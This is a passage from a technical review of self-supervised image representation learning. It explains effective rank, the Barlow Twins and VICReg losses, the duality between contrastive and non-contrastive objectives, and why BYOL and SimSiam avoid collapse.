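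Alignment worsened in all four cases, as it did in all four on CIFAR-10. Embeddings spreading out can raise the alignment loss, but this does not account for the rise in MoCo v2. Its uniformity loss of −3.60 implies that random embeddings were already at an average squared distance of at least 1.8, and the average cannot go much above 2. Divided by that distance, the alignment loss rose from at most 0.26 to at least 0.33. The embeddings of matching views became relatively less close but used more dimensions, which improved the probe's results.

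W₂ is much less informative for comparing different methods. MoCo v2 with the extra loss and plain BYOL had almost the same accuracy, 63.68% and 63.66%, but their W₂ values were 0.28 and 1.20.

### Effective rank and accuracy

Another common measure is the *effective rank*. It starts from the singular values σ₁, σ₂, … of the matrix whose rows are the embeddings, divides each by their sum to get shares p_k, and computes

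$$\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k\log p_k\right)$$

The effective rank is d when all d singular values are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. Two singular values with shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give an effective rank of 1.38, although the ordinary rank is 2. Effective rank therefore reveals what *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) calls soft collapse, in which every dimension has some variance but most have very little. A widely used version, RankMe, estimates representation quality without labels.

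*Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (Jeong, Kim and Hero, 2025) modifies SimCLR so that the encoder outputs a normal distribution for each image instead of a point. Training samples an embedding from this distribution and penalizes the distribution's divergence from a standard normal. On CIFAR-100, the number of dominant singular values nearly doubled, and accuracy rose from 49.56% to 54.58%. On CIFAR-10, the singular value spectrum became flatter and accuracy rose by 3 points. But accuracy fell by 1.3 points on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.3 on STL-10. The method also adds noise to every embedding, so the gains may not come from the extra dimensions.

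Manna and colleagues deliberately removed dimensions from a model without a projector, fixing 312 of the representation's 512 coordinates at zero throughout training. Nearest-neighbour accuracy fell from 84.5% to 83.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.8% to 49.4% on CIFAR-100. These drops are surprisingly small for a loss of three fifths of the coordinates, though the drop was larger on CIFAR-100, which has more classes.

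A lower rank can also have little visible effect on test accuracy if the test is too easy or the encoder too weak. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (2026) reports two CIFAR-10 runs with effective ranks of 2.1 and 21.0 but nearly the same probe accuracy, about 33%. A linear classifier on the raw pixels reached 32.1%, so neither encoder had learned much that a lower rank could have affected.

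In *Three Necessary Principles for Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning* (2026), the effective rank stayed low in runs with attraction alone. Adding a contrastive term raised the rank but did not keep it stable. An explicit penalty on the distribution of the embeddings kept it stable, except in a run where the attractive term overpowered the penalty.

Comparisons between models are harder, because effective rank cannot exceed the number of dimensions and so favours encoders with large outputs. *IdEst* (Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot, 2026) compared 33 pretrained models and found a rank correlation of only 0.49 between RankMe and ImageNet probe accuracy. Neither the uniformity loss nor W₂ tracked accuracy consistently. Using RankMe to choose training settings within one method also gave mixed results. It led to the best available encoder for VICReg, at 69.1%, but for DINO, which trains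 a network to match a slowly updated copy of itself, it led to one with 63.6% when the best had 69.1%.

Whether accuracy rises with RankMe also depends on the type of test. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) examined 30 versions of CLIP, which trains an image encoder and a text encoder to match pictures with captions. Larger text encoders raised both RankMe and linear probe accuracy, but they can reduce zero-shot accuracy, which is measured by having the model classify images by comparing them with written class names, without a trained probe.

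Mordacq and colleagues found a stronger correlation, −0.74, with *intrinsic dimension*, the number of coordinates needed to locate a point within the shape that the data form. A helix extends in three directions, so its effective rank can be close to 3, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because a single number specifies a position along it. Better models tended to have lower intrinsic dimension. As DINO trained, its effective rank rose and its intrinsic dimension fell, so the embeddings spread into more directions even though fewer coordinates were needed to locate a point among them.

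## Barlow Twins and VICReg, which push dimensions apart instead of samples

InfoNCE pushes images apart but can still leave dimensions of the embedding unused. The losses of Barlow Twins and VICReg, two methods from 2021, directly penalize dimensions that barely vary across a batch or that duplicate one another.

### Barlow Twins

Zbontar, Jing and colleagues (2021), in *Barlow Twins*, borrowed an idea from the neuroscientist Horace Barlow, who proposed in 1961 that the senses recode redundant signals into independent ones. Their network embeds both views of every image in a batch. The method subtracts each coordinate's batch mean and computes the correlation between coordinate i of the first view and coordinate j of the second:

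$$R_{ij} = \frac{\sum_n z_{n,i}\,z'_{n,j}}{\sqrt{\sum_n z_{n,i}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_n (z'_{n,j})^2}}$$

Here z_n and z′_n are the embeddings of the two views of image n. The loss is

$$L_{BT} = \sum_i (1-R_{ii})^2 + \lambda\sum_i\sum_{j\neq i}R_{ij}^2$$

The first sum is the attractive term. For coordinates with variance one, the average squared difference between the two views is 2 − 2R_ii, so raising R_ii to 1 brings the views together. The second sum penalizes correlation between different coordinates. With 8,192 coordinates, it has about 67 million entries, compared with 8,192 in the first sum. Zbontar and colleagues got the best results with a small weight on the second sum, λ = 0.005.

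Correlations do not depend on scale, so shrinking the embeddings does not lower the loss. A coordinate that is constant across the batch has no variation to correlate. In practice, a small number added to the denominator makes its correlation 0, so the coordinate adds 1 to the loss.

The attractive term therefore already contains some repulsion. After 300 epochs (passes through the data) on ImageNet, the full loss reached 71.4% accuracy on the linear probe. Without the second sum, accuracy fell to 57.3%, but the representation did not collapse. With only the second sum, accuracy was 0.1%, the rate of guessing, because nothing related the two views. Removing batch normalization from the projector's hidden layers barely changed accuracy (71.2%), but removing it and also replacing correlations with unnormalized covariances lowered accuracy to 53.4%.

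### VICReg

Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021), in *VICReg*, gave each job its own term. The name stands for variance, invariance and covariance. For a batch of N images and d coordinates, the terms are

$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n\|z_n-z'_n\|^2$$

$$v(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_j\max\left(0,\;1-\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}_j+\epsilon}\right)$$

$$c(Z) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2$$

where Var_j is the variance of coordinate j across the batch, C is the covariance matrix and ε = 0.0001. The loss is

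$$L = \lambda s+\mu\left[v(Z)+v(Z')\right]+\nu\left[c(Z)+c(Z')\right]$$

with λ = μ = 25 and ν = 1 in the main experiments.

The invariance term s is ordinary attraction. The variance term v rules out complete collapse by penalizing any coordinate whose standard deviation is below 1. The covariance term c works against dimensional collapse but cannot prevent complete collapse, since constant coordinates have a covariance of 0.

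The table shows both losses for three arrangements of four images in two dimensions. The two views of each image are at the same point. The line has two images at (1, 1) and two at (−1, −1), and the square has one image at each of the four points (±1, ±1).

| Arrangement | Barlow Twins loss | VICReg loss |
|---|---|---|
| One point | 2 | 49.5 |
| Line | 0.01 | 3.56 |
| Square | 0 | 0 |

Neither loss explicitly compares different images, but the variance of a coordinate over the batch is half the average squared difference in that coordinate between all pairs of different images. Raising the variance therefore pushes images apart on average.

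The two methods perform differently when the branches that process the two views do not share weights. VICReg regularizes each branch separately, while Barlow Twins uses correlations between them. In tests by Bardes and colleagues, using separate weights lowered VICReg's accuracy by 2.1 points and Barlow Twins' by 4.5.

### How much weight the variance term needs

Bardes and colleagues also varied the three weights, training each network on ImageNet for 100 epochs.

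| Invariance (λ) | Variance (μ) | Covariance (ν) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Collapse |
| 25 | 0 | 1 | Collapse |
| 0 | 25 | 1 | Collapse |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 57.5% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Collapse |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | Collapse |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | Collapse |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 68.1% |
| 25 | 25 | 1 | 68.6% |
| 50 | 50 | 1 | 68.3% |

Attraction and variance alone gave 57.5%, close to the figure for Barlow Twins without its decorrelation term. Adding decorrelation raised this by 11 points, but only at a low relative weight. Halving every embedding divides the invariance term by 4 and the covariance term by 16, so shrinking the embeddings lowers both terms, and only the variance term counteracts this. This explains why weights of 1, 1, 1 failed and 5, 5, 1 worked, but not why 1, 10, 1 failed despite its strong variance term. Bardes and colleagues report that very different values of λ and μ made training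 unstable. In the row without attraction, "collapse" probably means useless embeddings rather than identical ones, since the variance term was still active.

In *The Standard Deviation in VICReg Buys a Safety Margin*, Dizayee (2026) measured the effect of the variance weight more finely on CIFAR-10, with three runs per setting. Dizayee also tested Bardes and colleagues' claim that the variance term must use the standard deviation because a penalty on the variance itself would lose its gradient as embeddings shrink. The weights below are on a different scale from those in the previous table.

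| Variance weight | Penalty on standard deviation | Penalty on variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | Collapse | – |
| 0.01 | 76.57% | – |
| 0.1 | 82.93% | Collapse |
| 0.3 | 88.15% | Collapse |
| 0.4 | – | 84.77% |
| 0.5 | 89.48% | 87.17% |
| 1 | 89.58% | 89.53% |
| 10 | 87.65% | 86.58% |
| 100 | Training diverged | Training diverged |

Accuracy again follows an inverted U, as it did when Wang and Isola varied the weight of alignment against uniformity. The two penalties perform equally well at the default weight of 1, so the standard deviation is not strictly necessary, but it prevents collapse at much lower weights.

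The earlier calculation of when a nearly collapsed encoder can escape also accounts for these thresholds. Suppose every coordinate has a small standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation between the two views. In Dizayee's scaling the attractive term is 2(1 − ρ)σ². With the penalty on the variance, and ignoring the covariance term, which shrinks as σ⁴, the loss is

$$L \approx 2(1-\rho)\sigma^2+2\mu(1-\sigma^2) = 2\mu+2\sigma^2(1-\rho-\mu)$$

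Spreading out lowers the loss only if μ > 1 − ρ. Here 1 − ρ is the ratio D₊/D from the earlier calculation, the squared distance between matching views divided by the squared distance between random views. The observed threshold lies between 0.35 and 0.4.

With the penalty on the standard deviation, the push falls in proportion to σ while the attractive loss falls as σ², so even a weak push eventually outweighs the attraction as σ shrinks. This no longer holds once σ drops below √ε, or 0.01, where Dizayee's gradients show that the penalty behaves like the penalty on the variance, only 50 times as strong. The threshold weight should therefore be 50 times lower than with the variance penalty, at 0.007 to 0.008, and the observed threshold is between 0.003 and 0.01. Raising ε to 0.01 reduces the factor to 5 and raises the predicted threshold to between 0.07 and 0.08. In a single run at each weight,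 training collapsed at 0.05 and did not collapse at 0.1.

Setting the weights on both regularizing terms high also hurts accuracy. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Terver, Balestriero and colleagues, 2026), whose code Dizayee adapted, reports 90.12% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a variance weight of 1 and a covariance weight of 100. With both weights at 100, accuracy was 10%, the same as random guessing.

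### One sum, counted by images or by dimensions

*On the Duality Between Contrastive and Non-Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Garrido, Chen and colleagues, 2022) connects these losses to contrastive ones through a matrix identity. Let K, which earlier stood for the number of negatives, now be the matrix of embeddings in a batch, with one column per image and one row per dimension. Each entry of KᵀK is the dot product of two images' embeddings. Each entry of KKᵀ is the dot product of two dimensions' values across the batch, which is proportional to their covariance if the rows have mean zero.

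A *sample-contrastive* method penalizes similarity between different images, and a *dimension-contrastive* method penalizes similarity between different dimensions:

$$L_c = \sum_{i\neq j}(K^TK)_{ij}^2, \qquad L_{nc} = \sum_{i\neq j}(KK^T)_{ij}^2$$

The identity is

$$L_{nc}+\sum_{j}\|\text{row}_j\|^4 = L_c+\sum_{i}\|\text{column}_i\|^4$$

For the proof, recall that the squared entries of a symmetric matrix A add up to the trace of AA, where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. Moving a factor from the front of a product to the back leaves the trace unchanged, so

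$$\mathrm{tr}(K^TK\,K^TK) = \mathrm{tr}(K\,K^TK\,K^T)$$

The left side is the sum of all squared entries of KᵀK, and the right side is the same sum for KKᵀ. The diagonal entries of KᵀK are the squared lengths of the columns, and those of KKᵀ are the squared lengths of the rows. Separating the diagonal entries from the rest on each side gives the identity.

For example, take three images with embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1):

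$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad KK^T=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\quad K^TK=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\\1&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

In KKᵀ, the squared off-diagonal entries add up to L_nc = 2 and the squared diagonal entries to 8. In KᵀK, the squared off-diagonal entries add up to L_c = 4 and the squared diagonal entries to 6. The squared entries of each matrix total 10.

The shared total is also the sum of the squared eigenvalues of either matrix. For N embeddings of length one, the eigenvalues add up to N, and the sum of their squares is lowest when N is split equally among all d dimensions. Penalizing similarity between the embeddings of different images therefore also discourages dimensional collapse, although the training dynamics described in the previous section can still cause it.

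A contrastive loss that uses squared similarities directly is the *spectral contrastive loss*, which HaoChen and colleagues introduced in 2021:

$$L_{SCL} = -2\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,x^+)}\left[f(x)^Tf(x^+)\right]+\mathbb{E}_{x,x^-}\left[\left(f(x)^Tf(x^-)\right)^2\right]$$

Here x and x⁺ are a positive pair, and x and x⁻ are independent inputs. *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* derives this loss from a regression problem that fits f(x)ᵀf(x′) to the ratio between how often x and x′ occur as a positive pair and how often they would occur together by chance. Expanding the squared error gives the two terms above plus a constant.

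The second term contains only comparisons between inputs, but it also equals

$$\sum_{i,j}\left(\mathbb{E}_x\left[f_i(x)f_j(x)\right]\right)^2$$

where f_i(x) is the i-th coordinate of the embedding. This form contains only comparisons between dimensions, so it is the identity again, with averages over all the data in place of a batch.

### What normalization changes

L_c and L_nc differ only by the lengths of the rows and columns. If every column has length 1 and every row has length √(N/d), then

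$$L_{nc} = L_c+N-\frac{N^2}{d}$$

The difference is a constant, so the same embeddings minimize both. But most methods normalize only the rows or only the columns. SimCLR gives every column length 1, and Barlow Twins gives all the rows the same length. VICReg's variance term makes the row lengths only approximately equal.

With normalized columns, the sum of the rows' fourth powers can lie anywhere between N²/d and N². Garrido and colleagues measured a sum of 2,061 on 1,024 images for a trained SimCLR network with 512-dimensional embeddings, very close to the minimum of 2,048 and far below the maximum of about a million. Normalizing the embeddings had nearly equalized the dimensions as well. The reverse held less exactly. With normalized rows, the columns' sum for a VICReg network with 8,192 dimensions was about 27% above its minimum.

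Even with suitable normalization, the identity covers only the repulsive penalties L_c and L_nc. InfoNCE uses exponentials instead of squares. A squared penalty penalizes opposite embeddings as much as identical ones and is lowest when they are perpendicular, while InfoNCE keeps pushing embeddings apart past the right angle. This difference matters little in high dimensions, because InfoNCE's ideal uniform distribution makes random embeddings nearly perpendicular.

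*Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* reports that SimCLR's objective remains consistent at any batch size, whereas those of Barlow Twins and VICReg are biased in small batches. The bias arises because they square quantities estimated from the batch. Two independent coordinates with variance 1 have a true covariance of 0, but the square of the covariance estimated from N images averages about 1/N. With 8,192 dimensions and 2,048 images, this adds about 4 to VICReg's covariance term even if the coordinates are uncorrelated.

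The bias does little harm at ordinary batch sizes. Bardes and colleagues found that reducing the batch from 2,048 to 128 lowered VICReg's accuracy from 68.6% to 67.3%. The bias may contribute to the sharp drop that Almpanakis and Kreshuk saw at batch sizes below 16.

### From VICReg to SimCLR in three steps

To test the equivalence in practice, Garrido and colleagues changed VICReg into SimCLR one component at a time:

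- VICReg-exp replaces the squares in the covariance term with a sum of exponentials and a logarithm, as in InfoNCE.
- VICReg-ctr transposes the embedding matrix before computing the variance and covariance terms, so the repulsion now acts between images.
- SimCLR then differs mainly in how it chooses negative pairs.

All the networks trained on ImageNet for 100 epochs. The table shows accuracy with a projector whose two hidden layers had 8,192 units each.

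| Method | 256 dimensions | 1,024 dimensions | 8,192 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| VICReg | 65.01% | 68.06% | 68.13% |
| VICReg-exp | 65.24% | 67.86% | 67.93% |
| VICReg-ctr | 67.72% | 67.84% | 67.73% |
| SimCLR, original settings | 66.11% | 66.00% | 66.08% |
| SimCLR, tuned | 68.45% | 68.49% | 68.68% |

At 1,024 dimensions and above, switching from repulsion between dimensions to repulsion between images changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. This is the cleanest evidence that the two are equivalent, because the switch leaves most of the loss unchanged. At 256 dimensions, repulsion between images gave 2.5 points higher accuracy.

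The tuned SimCLR matched the 68.6% that Bardes and colleagues had reported for VICReg after 100 epochs. In their comparison, SimCLR had reached only 64.4%. Garrido and colleagues closed this gap by using VICReg's larger projector, a temperature of 0.15 and a different learning rate. They also corrected an error in popular SimCLR code that made the gradients too small when training ran on several processors. None of these changes altered the form of the loss. After 1,000 epochs, a SimCLR variant with standardized dimensions reached 72.6% and VICReg 73.3%. Garrido and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to tuning, which was impractical to repeat at that length.

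Standardizing the dimensions did not change SimCLR's best accuracy at 100 epochs. In the opposite test, Bardes and colleagues scaled VICReg's embeddings to length one, and accuracy fell from 68.6% to 65.1%. That scaling also makes all three terms of VICReg's loss much smaller, by different factors, so poorly balanced weights could account for some of the drop.

These results undercut the claim that non-contrastive methods need no repulsion, at least for Barlow Twins and VICReg. Neither method needs negative pairs, but VICReg collapses without its variance term, and its best accuracy changes little when its repulsion is applied to images instead of dimensions.

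### How many dimensions the embedding needs

Early experiments suggested that dimension-contrastive methods depend on very large embeddings. Zbontar and colleagues found that Barlow Twins kept improving as its embedding grew to around 16,000 dimensions, whereas SimCLR and BYOL soon levelled off. This was surprising because the representation had only 2,048 dimensions. VICReg's accuracy rose from 55.9% with 256 embedding dimensions to 68.6% with 8,192.

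The VICReg test changed the width of the projector's hidden layers and its output together, but Garrido and colleagues separated the two. Retuning the loss weights raised accuracy at 256 dimensions to 61.36%, and keeping the hidden layers at 8,192 units raised it further, to 65.01%. The gap between 256 and 8,192 dimensions shrank from 12.7 points to 3.1. The best covariance weight was 4 at 256 dimensions and 0.5 at 8,192, so an experiment that keeps the weights fixed, as Zbontar and colleagues did with λ, exaggerates the importance of output size.

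SimCLR's embeddings can also lose many dimensions without lowering the probe's accuracy much. Garrido and colleagues trained versions of SimCLR that used the absolute value or the square of each cosine, with 512-dimensional embeddings. The absolute-value version kept almost all its dimensions, while ordinary SimCLR started to lose them at around 256 and the squared version at around 64. All three had nearly the same accuracy. The squared version is the most similar to L_c, so the low rank of its embeddings also shows how far a trained network can be from the minimum of its loss.

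### Evidence that the two kinds of repulsion differ

If repulsion between images and repulsion between dimensions had the same effect, adding one to the other should bring little benefit. *DimCL* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2023) tested this by applying InfoNCE to the rows of the embedding matrix and adding the result to existing losses. SimCLR's accuracy rose from 58.21% to 61.75% on CIFAR-100 with a small encoder (ResNet-18), but only from 75.96% to 76.52% on ImageNet-100. SimSiam, which has no explicit repulsion, gained more, with increases of 10.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.4 on ImageNet-100. The SimCLR gains suggest that the two kinds of repulsion are not fully redundant in a 200-epoch training run, though the added loss also attracts matching views and may partly make up for a poorly tuned baseline.

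Kokilepersaud, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2025) argue in *AdaDim* that the two kinds of repulsion help at different stages of training. They used an approximate measure to track how much information the representation and the embedding share. Early in training, both gained new dimensions and the shared information rose. Later, the representation kept spreading out while the embedding did not, and the shared information levelled off or fell. They attribute the early phase to decorrelation and the later one to samples spreading evenly. Their method shifts the balance between the two during training and improved on common baselines by up to 3 points. This is compatible with the results of Garrido and colleagues, who compared networks at the end of training, because two losses can produce equally good encoders in different ways and a mixture may do so faster.

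Covariance penalties, like the W₂ metric, have the same value for distributions that share a mean and covariance but differ in shape. *VISReg* (2026) therefore keeps VICReg's variance term but replaces the covariance term with one that compares the distribution's whole shape to that of an isotropic Gaussian, a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction.

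## BYOL and SimSiam, which have no explicit repulsion

VICReg collapses without its variance term. BYOL and SimSiam have neither a variance term nor negatives, so their losses contain only attraction, and a constant encoder minimizes them. Training still spreads the embeddings out, as long as it treats the two branches of the network differently.

### Two unequal branches

BYOL, short for Bootstrap Your Own Latent, has an *online* branch and a *target* branch. Each contains an encoder and a projector. The online branch also has the predictor, a two-layer network like the projector. One view of an image passes through each branch, and the loss compares the predictor's output q with the target embedding z′ after scaling both to length one:

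$$L = \left\|\frac{q}{\|q\|}-\frac{z'}{\|z'\|}\right\|^2 = 2-2\cos(q,z')$$

The views then swap branches, and the two losses are added. Gradient descent changes only the online weights θ. After each step, the target weights ξ move a little towards them:

$$\xi \leftarrow m\,\xi+(1-m)\,\theta$$

The coefficient m starts at 0.996 and rises to 1 during training. At 0.996, the target network's weights are roughly an average of the online network's weights over the last 250 steps.

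The idea for BYOL came from an experiment with a frozen, randomly initialized network, whose representation gave 1.4% accuracy on ImageNet. A second network trained to predict the frozen network's outputs reached 18.8%. BYOL in effect repeats this step continuously, using each improved network to update the target.

SimSiam drops the moving average and uses the current encoder in both branches, with the stop-gradient on the target embedding.

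### Which parts are needed

The table combines ImageNet results from *Bootstrap your own latent*, after 300 epochs, and *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, after 100.

| Variant | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 72.5% | 67.7% |
| No predictor | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| No stop-gradient | – | 0.1% |
| Predictor frozen at random weights | – | 1.5% |
| Target never updated | 18.8% | – |
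| Target is the current encoder | 0.3% | 67.7% (default) |
| Target is the current encoder, predictor learns faster | 66.5% | – |

SimSiam works without a moving average, and so does BYOL if its predictor has a higher learning rate. The moving average is therefore not essential, although BYOL's 0.3% accuracy without it had seemed to show that it was. It may matter mainly because a slowly changing target gives the predictor time to keep up. SimSiam with a frozen predictor also fails, but not by collapsing, since its loss stays high and collapse would drive the loss to its minimum.

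Without a predictor, SimSiam's stop-gradient does not prevent collapse. Each view serves once as the constant target and once as the embedding to be adjusted, so the stop-gradient only halves the total gradient.

Training without negatives has some benefits. With cropping as the only augmentation, BYOL reached 59.4% accuracy and SimCLR 40.3%. Without colour augmentation, SimCLR can rely on colour alone, while BYOL has to predict whatever the target embedding contains. BYOL's accuracy was also stable for batches of 256 to 4,096 images. Adding InfoNCE's repulsive term to BYOL lowered accuracy to 70.9%, and tuning the temperature only brought it back to the original BYOL's accuracy.

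### A model with two numbers

Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, explained the role of the predictor with linear networks. In one dimension, the encoder multiplies its input by a number w and the predictor multiplies the result by p. Suppose the input x has variance 1, and each view adds independent noise with variance 0.25. With sg for the stop-gradient, the loss is

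$$J = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\left[(p\,w\,x_1-\mathrm{sg}(w\,x_2))^2\right]$$

The average of x₁² is 1.25 and the average of x₁x₂ is 1, so gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = p\,w\,(1-1.25p), \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} = w^2(1-1.25p)$$

Without a predictor, p is fixed at 1, so dw/dt = −0.25w and the only fixed point is w = 0. The best prediction of x₂ given x₁ is 0.8x₁, because part of x₁ is noise that x₂ does not share. As a prediction of wx₂, the embedding wx₁ is therefore too large on average. Gradient descent shrinks w to correct this, but the target shrinks too, so the prediction remains too large.

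A trainable predictor can make the correction instead. Once p reaches 0.8, both derivatives are zero for any w, so the encoder no longer has to shrink.

The stop-gradient is necessary even with a predictor. Without it, the encoder follows

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -w\,(1.25p^2-2p+1.25)$$

The expression in brackets is never below 0.45, so w goes to zero regardless of the predictor. Shrinking w reduces the loss by shrinking both the prediction and the target, but the stop-gradient excludes the effect on the target from the encoder's gradient.

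Whether the encoder collapses also depends on where it starts. The equations for w and p keep w² − p² constant, which determines the end point:

| Starting w | Starting p | Final w | Final p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.87 |

In the first row, the loss rises from 0.13 to 0.20 during training, although w = 0 would make it zero. The loss can rise because the encoder's updates do not follow the gradient of the full loss. In the last row, w reaches zero while p is still above 0.8.

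A predictor that learns four times as fast prevents collapse in the last case, but w ends at only 0.4. If the predictor were always optimal, p would be 0.8 from the start and w would never change. Tian and colleagues saw something similar in a real network. On STL-10, repeatedly setting a linear predictor to its estimated optimum gave at most 40.67% accuracy, compared with 74% to 75% for one trained by gradient descent. With an optimal linear predictor, BYOL also avoided collapse without a moving average, but its ImageNet accuracy was only 52.5%.

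### Weight decay and many dimensions

Training usually includes *weight decay*, which continually shrinks all weights in proportion to their size. In the model, it subtracts ηw and ηp from the derivatives of w and p. The difference between w² and p² then fades, so the encoder's weight ends up the same size as the predictor's. With η = 0.04 and equal starting weights, both settle at about 0.76 if they start above 0.04 and go to zero if they start below it. If η exceeds 0.2, collapse is unavoidable.

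With many dimensions, w and p become matrices. Tian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the predictor matrix comes to have the same eigenvectors as the embeddings' *correlation matrix*, the average of zzᵀ. Each eigenvector direction then follows the two-number model separately, so some directions can survive while weaker ones collapse. In a ResNet-18 trained with BYOL on STL-10, the two matrices' eigenvectors gradually aligned, and some eigenvalues of the correlation matrix grew while others shrank towards zero.

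The proof assumes a symmetric predictor matrix, so it does not cover the unrestricted predictor that SimSiam uses. On STL-10, a symmetric linear predictor reached 75.09% with a moving-average target but only 36.62% without one, while an unrestricted predictor still reached 72.85% without one. The theory explains the symmetric predictor's failure and correctly predicted that a higher learning rate for the predictor would fix it.

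### DirectPred

If the theory is right, there should be no need to train the predictor. With weight decay, p² approaches w², which in the model is the variance of the embedding along that direction. Tian and colleagues therefore estimated the eigenvalues s_j of the correlation matrix during training and set the predictor's strength along each eigenvector to

$$p_j = \sqrt{s_j}+\epsilon\,\max_i s_i$$

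The small second term helps weak directions grow. They called the method DirectPred and compared it with trained predictors in BYOL on ImageNet:

| Predictor | 60 epochs | 300 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, trained | 59.4% | 69.9% |
| Linear, DirectPred | 64.4% | 72.4% |
| Two-layer, trained | 64.7% | 72.5% |

A linear predictor whose weights are set by a formula does as well as BYOL's usual nonlinear one. This is good evidence that the theory is right about what the predictor needs to do, though a trained two-layer predictor may do it in a different way.

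### Hidden repulsion from the common mean

In *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for repulsion in the gradient. They split each normalized embedding into the batch mean o, which all images share, and a residual r, which is specific to the image. In a collapsed network, every residual is zero.

A contrastive loss with one random negative per image reached 36.21% accuracy on CIFAR-100. Pushing embeddings away from only the mean part of the negative, which all images share, raised accuracy to 47.41%, while pushing them away from only its residual led to collapse. A single random negative therefore prevents collapse through its mean part.

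SimSiam pulls the prediction for one view towards the plain embedding Z of the other. If the target were instead the other view's prediction P, so that both branches had a predictor, the network would collapse. The difference Z − P must therefore contain whatever prevents collapse. Zhang and colleagues split this difference into its mean and residual too, and trained with each part separately:

| Part of Z − P kept | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
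|---|---|
| Both | 66.62% |
| Mean only | 48.08% |
| Residual only | 66.15% |
| Neither | 1% (collapse) |

The mean part points partly away from the average prediction, so it counteracts the drift of all embeddings towards one point. A predictor that only adds a trainable vector has much the same effect. It reached 49.82%, and its learned vector was almost parallel to the mean embedding (cosine 0.99).

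At very high temperatures, InfoNCE's repulsion also only removes the mean. Removing the mean does not break up two opposite clusters, which may be why accuracy stays below 50%.

The residual part prevents collapse by itself and accounts for nearly all of the accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to decorrelation. A linear predictor learns how the coordinates of the embedding are correlated, and training pushes the predictor towards the identity matrix, which would mean the coordinates are uncorrelated. They found that the covariance between coordinates fell during SimSiam training after the first few epochs, as it did with InfoNCE. This evidence is weaker than the evidence for the mean, because the argument assumes a one-layer predictor and the falling covariance could have other causes.

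Zhang and colleagues also dispute SimSiam's original explanation, in which the predictor approximates an average over many augmentations. When they removed the predictor and used an actual average over the other views of each image as the target, the network still collapsed, even with 25 views. It also collapsed when they reversed the roles and trained the encoder to match the predictor's output. The two-number model gives the same result, because the encoder is trained toward a target 0.8 times its own output, so w shrinks to zero.

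### Hidden repulsion as variance regularization

Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke (2022), in *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL*, connect the predictor to VICReg's variance term. They analysed DirectPred-style predictors, whose strength λ along each eigenvector is a power of the variance there. With squared distance as the loss, the component of an embedding along that eigenvector follows

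$$\frac{dz}{dt} \propto \lambda(1-\lambda)\,z$$

If λ is below 1, the component grows and the embeddings spread out along that direction, and if λ is above 1, they contract. VICReg's variance term, by contrast, only stops a standard deviation from falling below 1.

BYOL and SimSiam normally use cosine similarity, which ignores length, so no particular variance can be the goal. Near equality, the direction of change instead depends on the sign of

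$$\sum_{k\neq m}\lambda_k(\lambda_k-\lambda_m)$$

If two directions have strengths 1 and 0.5, the sum is −0.25 for the stronger one, which shrinks, and 0.5 for the weaker one, which grows. The strengths stop changing when they are equal.

Trained networks do not get that far. In CIFAR-100 tests by Fang and colleagues, BYOL had a W₂ of 1.20, the same as embeddings spread evenly over only 8% of the available dimensions. One reason may be the leading factor λ, which slows growth in weak directions, much as the second linear layer did in the analysis by Jing and colleagues. A direction's relative growth rate is 0.0099 at λ = 0.01, compared with 0.25 at λ = 0.5.

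Halvagal and colleagues removed this factor in a modified loss called IsoLoss. On CIFAR-100 with a moving-average target, IsoLoss reached 69.0% accuracy, compared with 66.6% for DirectPred and 70.5% for BYOL with its nonlinear predictor. Without the moving average, IsoLoss reached 64.3%, while DirectPred failed to train and reached only 1.6%. This supports the suggestion by Tian and colleagues that the moving average helps weak directions grow.

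### Where the accounts agree and conflict

The explanations based on the mean and on variance may partly describe the same effect. DirectPred uses the correlation matrix without subtracting the mean, and Tian and colleagues found that subtracting it hurt performance. If all embeddings share a large mean, the strongest eigenvector of this matrix points roughly along that mean. Shrinking the strongest direction then removes much of the mean.

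Without a predictor, Tian and colleagues predict collapse for squared distance, while Halvagal and colleagues predict no learning. They differ because Halvagal and colleagues average the augmentation noise away in their equations. In the two-number model, noise with variance σ² gives dw/dt = −σ²w, so w shrinks whenever there is noise. Halvagal and colleagues used a noise variance of 0.01 in their simulations, so any shrinkage would have been 25 times slower than in the example above. For cosine similarity, they predict very slow learning without collapse, but SimSiam did collapse without its predictor on ImageNet, so the noise from real augmentations is evidently too strong to leave out of the equations.

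### The dispute over batch normalization

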